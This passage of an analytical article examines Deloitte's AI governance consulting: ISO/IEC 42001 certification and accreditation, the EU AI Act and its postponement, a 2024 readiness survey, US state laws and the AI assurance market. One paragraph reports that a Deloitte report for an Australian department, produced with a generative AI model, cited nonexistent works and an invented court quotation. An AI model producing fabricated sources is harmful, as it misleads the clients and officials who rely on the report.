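Deloitte writes that the pillars align with the standard's core requirements and address most of the requirements in AI regulations worldwide. It gives no clause-by-clause comparison to support either claim. The second claim is very broad, and the AI Act alone contains duties that have no obvious place in the pillars, such as registering a system in an EU database.

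Four of the five pillars follow an AI system from its data to its daily use. ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly about the organisation, so the governance pillar has to cover the scope of the management system, the AI policy, staff competence, internal audits and management reviews. Deloitte mentions audits and competence in its summary of the standard on the same page, but not in its descriptions of the pillars. A certification auditor will ask about both. However, the pillars do direct attention to how particular models perform, which a company can neglect when it is mainly trying to get a certificate.

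Deloitte also recommends seven "no-regret" steps for companies that have not yet chosen a framework. They should form an AI governance committee, define AI and list their systems, document the systems' specifications, write an AI policy, track regulation, assess risks and impacts, and promote AI literacy. Most of these steps are sound. A list of systems, for example, helps a company classify them under the AI Act and decide what its ISO management system should cover, and NIST includes such a list among its subcategories.

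A company could still regret some of the steps. A bank that already has a committee for model risk may gain little from a second one, and NIST advises against treating AI risk in isolation. A company that invents its own definition of AI may have to repeat the inventory when it applies the legal definition. Deloitte's term for tracking new rules, "dynamic regulatory intelligence", could mean a paid subscription or a lawyer who checks the Official Journal.

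### The route to a certificate

After these steps the bank would still need to set up the management system and run it long enough to produce records for an auditor. Deloitte can help with most of this preparation. Business Cafe reports that Deloitte considers the standard significant for more than certification. A company can stop after this preparation and use the standard without a certificate.

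If the bank wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it hires a certification body. DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* lists the usual sequence as a stage 1 audit of documents, a stage 2 audit of practice, surveillance and recertification. The scope of the certificate matters as much as the result, because a bank that certifies only the team running its chatbot can truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that doesn't cover its credit model.

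A client should also ask whether the certification body is accredited. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* defines accreditation as independent recognition that a certifier has the competence, impartiality and processes for the work. National accreditation bodies grant it. The standard that sets AI-specific requirements for certifiers of AI management systems is recent; iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) dates it to 7 July 2025.

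Some large certifiers were accredited only after that. According to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025), the British certifier BSI announced in November 2025 that it was the first to be accredited by the UK's national body, in addition to its Dutch accreditation. DQS (2026) announced an American accreditation in February 2026. A buyer comparing two certificates should therefore check who issued each one and under which accreditation.

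### Why the adviser cannot also be the certifier

Certification rules separate advice from certification so that firms don't check their own work. NABCB, India's accreditation body, quotes the relevant clause of ISO/IEC 42006 in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or act as their external data protection officer.

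Under the ban, a Deloitte firm that certified the bank's AI management system would have to give up consulting on the bank's systems for cybersecurity and risk management, work that could easily be worth more than the audit.

BSI sells both consulting and certification, but its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* carries a notice that it cannot provide both to the same client where there may be a conflict of interest. PwC, which like Deloitte is one of the Big Four, separates the two services in a similar way in Canada. According to PwC's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification*, the firm certifies some clients and offers gap analysis, system design and internal audits to clients that it does not certify. PwC does offer companies seeking certification a pre-assessment that indicates how they would do in the formal audit; a certifier can tell a client that its policy would fail, but it should not write the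 new policy.

It is unclear whether any Deloitte firm is accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. On its page about the standard, the British firm offers to help clients prepare for certification and mentions no accreditation of its own. The US firm lists "certifications" among its areas of expertise, which could refer to other standards or to preparing clients for an audit by another body. PwC's example shows that a Big Four firm can be accredited. A client can find out by asking the Deloitte firm for its accreditation certificate and checking it with the national body that issued it.

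Deloitte's limits on services to audit clients, stated in both the 2021 comments and the 2023 presentation, apply whether or not the client seeks an ISO certificate. If Deloitte audits the bank's accounts, the bank may have to buy its AI controls from another firm. If Deloitte is only the bank's adviser, it can design the controls, but the bank then needs someone else to certify them. A large bank could end up paying three firms, one to audit its accounts, one to design its AI controls and one to certify them.

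### What the certificate proves under the AI Act

As with the supermarket chain's hiring tool, a certificate would show that the bank has a working procedure for testing its credit model, but not that the model predicts default well or treats men and women alike. BSI sells separate assessments of an AI system's performance, bias and robustness, which suggests that the management certificate doesn't cover them.

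Deloitte's British firm claims that the standard supports organisations in demonstrating compliance with laws such as the AI Act. That is accurate, because the bank could reuse its risk procedures, records and division of responsibilities when it prepares the credit model for the Act. It would still have to do the work specific to that model, including the conformity assessment. BSI sells conformity assessments under the Act separately, for high-risk biometric systems.

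A certificate does not create a presumption that the bank complies with the Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards. The standard lets an organisation set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept, whereas the Act requires providers to protect health, safety and fundamental rights whatever their objectives.

By late October 2026, the European bodies had published only one of their planned standards, on quality management. Of the planned standards, it is the closest in subject to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be able to reuse some of its procedures. But a certificate for one standard does not show compliance with the other. The benefit is even smaller for the bank, because the governance rules in banking law already cover most of its quality management duty.

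## How AI rules become paid work

Deloitte offered help with the AI Act before it became law. An undated Deloitte brochure for the automotive industry lists a gap analysis, an inventory of AI models, a roadmap to compliance and a conformity assessment. The brochure quotes fines from €10 million or 2% of turnover to €30 million or 6%, which roughly date it because they are the lowest and highest limits in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The final law changed the percentages to 1% and 7%. For the hypothetical bank, that lowered the bottom limit from €40 million to €20 million and raised the top one from €120 million to €140 million.

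Part of the offer was premature, because nobody could complete a conformity assessment under requirements that lawmakers were still negotiating, and at least one program in the advertised toolkit had only a working title. Car makers also had less use for the assessment than a bank would, because both the proposal and the final Act leave AI safety components in vehicles mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. The Act does, however, apply to a tool that a car maker uses to rank CVs.

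A client that bought early could still use the inventory, because it would need a list of its AI systems whatever the law's final wording. The gap analysis would have become outdated, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models and none of the exceptions in Article 6(3). The client would have had to repeat much of the classification.

### The 2024 survey

Once the Act was final, Deloitte's German firm commissioned a survey on how far companies had got with it. The polling company Civey questioned 500 business decision-makers online between 24 July and 14 August 2024. Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) reports that 48.6% of companies had "not yet seriously engaged" with preparing for the Act, a figure that combines the first two answer options for one question.

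| How intensively is your company engaging with the AI Act? | Share |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 19.7% |
| Little | 28.9% |
| Neutral | 25.2% |
| Intensively | 19.0% |
| Very intensively | 7.2% |

Deloitte adds that only 26.2%, the last two groups together, had "begun to address the issue". Its own figures contradict this, because only 19.7% had done nothing, and the companies that had done a little had also begun.

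The margin of error is 8.5 to 8.7 percentage points, so the true figure behind the 48.6% could be between about 40% and 57%. A simple random sample of 500 people would have a margin of about 4.4 points. Civey used quotas and weights to make its online sample representative. If the margin is at the usual 95% confidence level, the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 130 people.

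All the respondents also worked with AI in their companies and had heard of the Act. The survey therefore left out the companies least likely to have prepared, so the headline probably understates how many German companies were doing little.

More respondents felt well prepared (35.7%) than were engaging intensively (26.2%), though with these margins of error the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, some companies may have been overconfident, but others may have needed little preparation, for example because their only AI was a customer chatbot.

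The survey also found that only 7.5% of companies had a task force for the Act, 9.1% had given it to a department and 17.6% had a project, while 53.8% had none of these. The 53.8% would include a company that had changed its supplier contracts but taken none of these three measures. In a comment beside another question, a Deloitte partner says "many companies" are setting up task forces that report to the board, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.5% figure.

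Two partners, one from consulting and one from Deloitte Legal, wrote the foreword. They warn of fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, without mentioning that this limit applies only to prohibited practices, and think it likely that managers could also be liable. They then recommend a governance structure, a list of AI uses and new contract terms, all of which Deloitte sells. They say, reasonably, that companies had held back because European cybersecurity rules with nearer deadlines were already using up staff and budgets. Deloitte also published results unfavourable to the Act, even though it was selling help with it: 52.3% expected the Act to restrict innovation, and 47.4% thought it would hinder their own AI projects.

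Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also commissioned a survey of 602 companies in various sectors in 2024. According to Silicon.eu's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act*, 24% had engaged with the Act, but only 3% in depth. Another 24% had never heard of it. Excluding those companies, as Deloitte's survey did, raises the engaged share to about 32%. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but both surveys suggest that most German companies had done little about the Act by then.

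In the Bitkom survey, 69% of companies wanted help with the Act, though not necessarily from consultants. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, called on the supervisory authorities to guide companies as well as enforce the rules. Both surveys predate the first duties under the Act, so neither can show how ready companies are in late 2026.

### Advice after the postponement

The Omnibus gave companies a reason to put the work off. *The AI Omnibus*, a May 2026 article by Deloitte's British firm, advises them to use the extra time to build AI governance. It calls sorting systems by risk and documenting controls "non-negotiable".

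Much of this is good advice. The high-risk requirements are still coming, and a bank that has not listed its AI systems cannot tell which deadlines apply to it. Deloitte also highlights the earlier deadlines, including those for marking AI-generated content. It notes that the Omnibus simplified registration for exempt systems but left the underlying assessment unchanged.

Deloitte does not separate work that will keep its value from work that a client may have to redo. The bank can finish its inventory now and ask for better terms when its CV tool contract comes up for renewal. Commissioning detailed accuracy tests for the credit model is riskier because the relevant standard is unfinished. A bank that paid for such tests in 2025 to meet the old August 2026 deadline spent the money 16 months earlier than necessary and may have to spend some of it again.

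Deloitte acknowledges that the standards could be late again and that the EU has published no detailed plan for that case. But it considers another postponement "highly unlikely", without giving a reason. Late standards were a main cause of the first postponement, so a client might prefer a contract in stages, with the technical work last.

Deloitte also recommends continued spending on AI skills, although the Omnibus softened the general AI literacy requirement. Deloitte correctly notes that the separate rules on human oversight of high-risk systems still apply, so loan officers who can override the bank's credit model need to know when to do so. For other staff, it argues that a company cannot use AI responsibly without adequate literacy. This is plausible, but Deloitte sells the training and gives no evidence of how much is enough.

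Deloitte cited the approaching deadline as a reason to act in 2024 and its postponement as a reason to act in 2026. Both pieces of advice can be right, but both benefit a firm that sells the work it recommends. A client could ask Deloitte which tasks it would advise postponing, since the article names none.

### American laws that reward a voluntary framework

Nobody can be fined for ignoring the NIST framework, so American companies need another reason to pay for help with it. A state can create one by protecting companies that follow a recognised framework. Colorado was the first to try this, in 2024. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), companies using AI for important decisions about people could have shown "reasonable care" by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework.

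Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST and contains no defence for following a framework. From January 2027, companies must tell people when AI will materially influence such a decision. If the outcome is adverse, they must explain the AI's role within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

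Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) estimates that many businesses had already adopted procedures that the state no longer requires. A company that paid for a Colorado risk programme may still find it useful, but the programme no longer provides the legal benefit. The firm still recommends an inventory of AI systems, because companies need one to send the right notices.

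Texas still offers some protection. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile (a 2024 supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework) or another recognised framework. A company that discovers the violation through testing, or through feedback from someone else, is protected without following any framework. The software vendor Modulos describes the protection more broadly in its advertising, as a safe harbour for organisations that substantially comply with NIST's framework.

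The risk in Texas is also limited. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and a company first has 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a correctable violation and up to $200,000 for an uncorrectable one, with daily penalties for continuing violations. The discrimination ban covers only intentional acts, and a federally insured bank that obeys banking law automatically complies with the ban. An American bank would have little reason to buy a NIST comparison for the Texas defence alone.

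Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a company whose AI controls critical infrastructure must write a risk policy that considers NIST's guidance. This requirement could create work for advisers in sectors such as energy. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they use outside standards, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an overview for the Future of Privacy Forum.

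Connecticut may become a better market for outside assessors. National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) reports that the governor signed the state's new AI law on 27 May. Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) describes the law's voluntary scheme, which starts in October 2026 and lets third parties run state-approved compliance programmes. Companies that follow an approved programme count as complying with the state's privacy and consumer protection laws. The law also lets courts consider whether an employer tested a hiring tool for bias, which gives employers a reason to pay for testing.

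Fryc claims more broadly that American courts already use NIST's AI framework to decide whether a company took reasonable care. The two rulings quoted in support, from 2000 and 2012, predate the framework and concern a school district and a cruise line. They show that a court could accept the framework as evidence, which is still a reason to follow it. But Fryc also cites companies that followed industry standards and still had to pay punitive damages, in one case because the company knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

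### The market for AI assurance

A gap analysis is usually sold once, but a client may need a new assurance report every year. Richard Tedder, an audit partner at Deloitte, told Kissin in 2025 that companies would want assurance over AI that manages critical functions, and consumers would want it for AI services that handle their health or finances.

Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in Britain, was more cautious. Morgan said that an audit firm could face large liabilities if an AI product it had vouched for did not work, and that a model that keeps learning may react differently to the same situation. Morgan thought none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over a model. City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools* reported this as EY being far from launching a service, although Morgan's statement was about complete assurance.

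Services introduced since then are consistent with Morgan's caution. Deloitte's US firm focuses on controls over AI that affects financial reporting, and PwC certifies management systems in Canada. Neither service requires the firm to guarantee everything a model might do. Financial reporting is also an easy place for Deloitte to start because companies already pay auditors to examine controls there.

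The Big Four have many competitors. Kissin cites British government research that found hundreds of firms already supplying some form of AI assurance. Most of the supply came from AI developers, which raises doubts about independence and gives accounting firms a selling point. The work had no common standard, and some products sold as assurance were light advice or a check against a single law, so buyers have reason to ask which criteria an assessor will use.

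The Big Four are clearly investing in AI, but hiring figures do not show how much of that investment is for assurance. The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* analysis of more than 50,000 advertisements. In 2025, AI roles made up almost 7% of the firms' postings and audit roles just under 3%. Many of the AI roles were for engineers, and the few that called for both audit and AI experience were mostly for building audit software.

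### What compliance costs

The best-known official estimates of the Act's costs come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. If the bank's credit model were average, the total would be €9,000 to €14,500. A company with no quality management system would pay far more, because the supporting study, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000. These figures are based on the draft law, and advisers' fees could be higher or lower.

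Deloitte's automotive brochure lists no prices, but one of the firm's fees is public because the client was a government. Australia's employment department hired Deloitte's Australian firm for about A$440,000 to review the rules and IT system behind automated penalties for jobseekers. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI model, and in October 2025 it agreed to repay the final instalment. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

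The Australian firm is legally separate from the Deloitte firms that sell AI Act services in Europe, but the job was close to what Deloitte now sells as AI assurance. A client could reasonably ask for a contract that requires Deloitte to disclose its use of AI and have a person check every reference.

Whether a fee is worth paying depends partly on the fine it might prevent. If the bank pays €200,000 for help with its high-risk systems, the fee is justified against the maximum fine of €60 million if it lowers the chance of that fine by a third of a percentage point. For a fine of €1 million, it would have to lower the chance by 20 percentage points. For a small company with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine is €150,000, which is less than the fee. But an authority could also order a system off the market, which might be worse than the fine for a company with one product.

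### Compliance on paper

A company can spend a good deal on procedures without making its AI any fairer or safer. In *When Organizations Rule*, Lauren Edelman and colleagues (2011) found that American judges in job discrimination cases increasingly treated the existence of policies such as grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment, without examining whether the procedures worked. If courts treat AI frameworks the same way, a company could gain legal protection from documents that have no effect on its models. Shook, Hardy & Bacon similarly criticize Colorado's original law, which they associate with "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks".

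The Big Four's publications emphasise procedures. In a master's thesis, *Auditing Financial Statements of Clients Using High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hadaoui (2026) sorted passages from the firms' public documents by theme. Governance and assurance, which the firms also sell as services, came up most. The firms wrote much less about the risk that a client's AI could lead to an error in an audit, and least about professional scepticism, an auditor's duty to question what a client says. These counts don't measure how well the firms do their work.

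Small companies and those new to regulation have the strongest case for expert help. A start-up that sells one credit-scoring model has most of the same provider duties as a large bank, and it may have no lawyer. Without advice, it could miss a duty or spend money on one that does not apply. The Commission's service desk and NIST's playbook are free, but neither includes a review of the start-up's training data.

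Such a company could buy a second opinion on one doubtful classification, or a bias test like the bank's, instead of a full readiness assessment. Buying only an AI policy would not change which people the model refuses.
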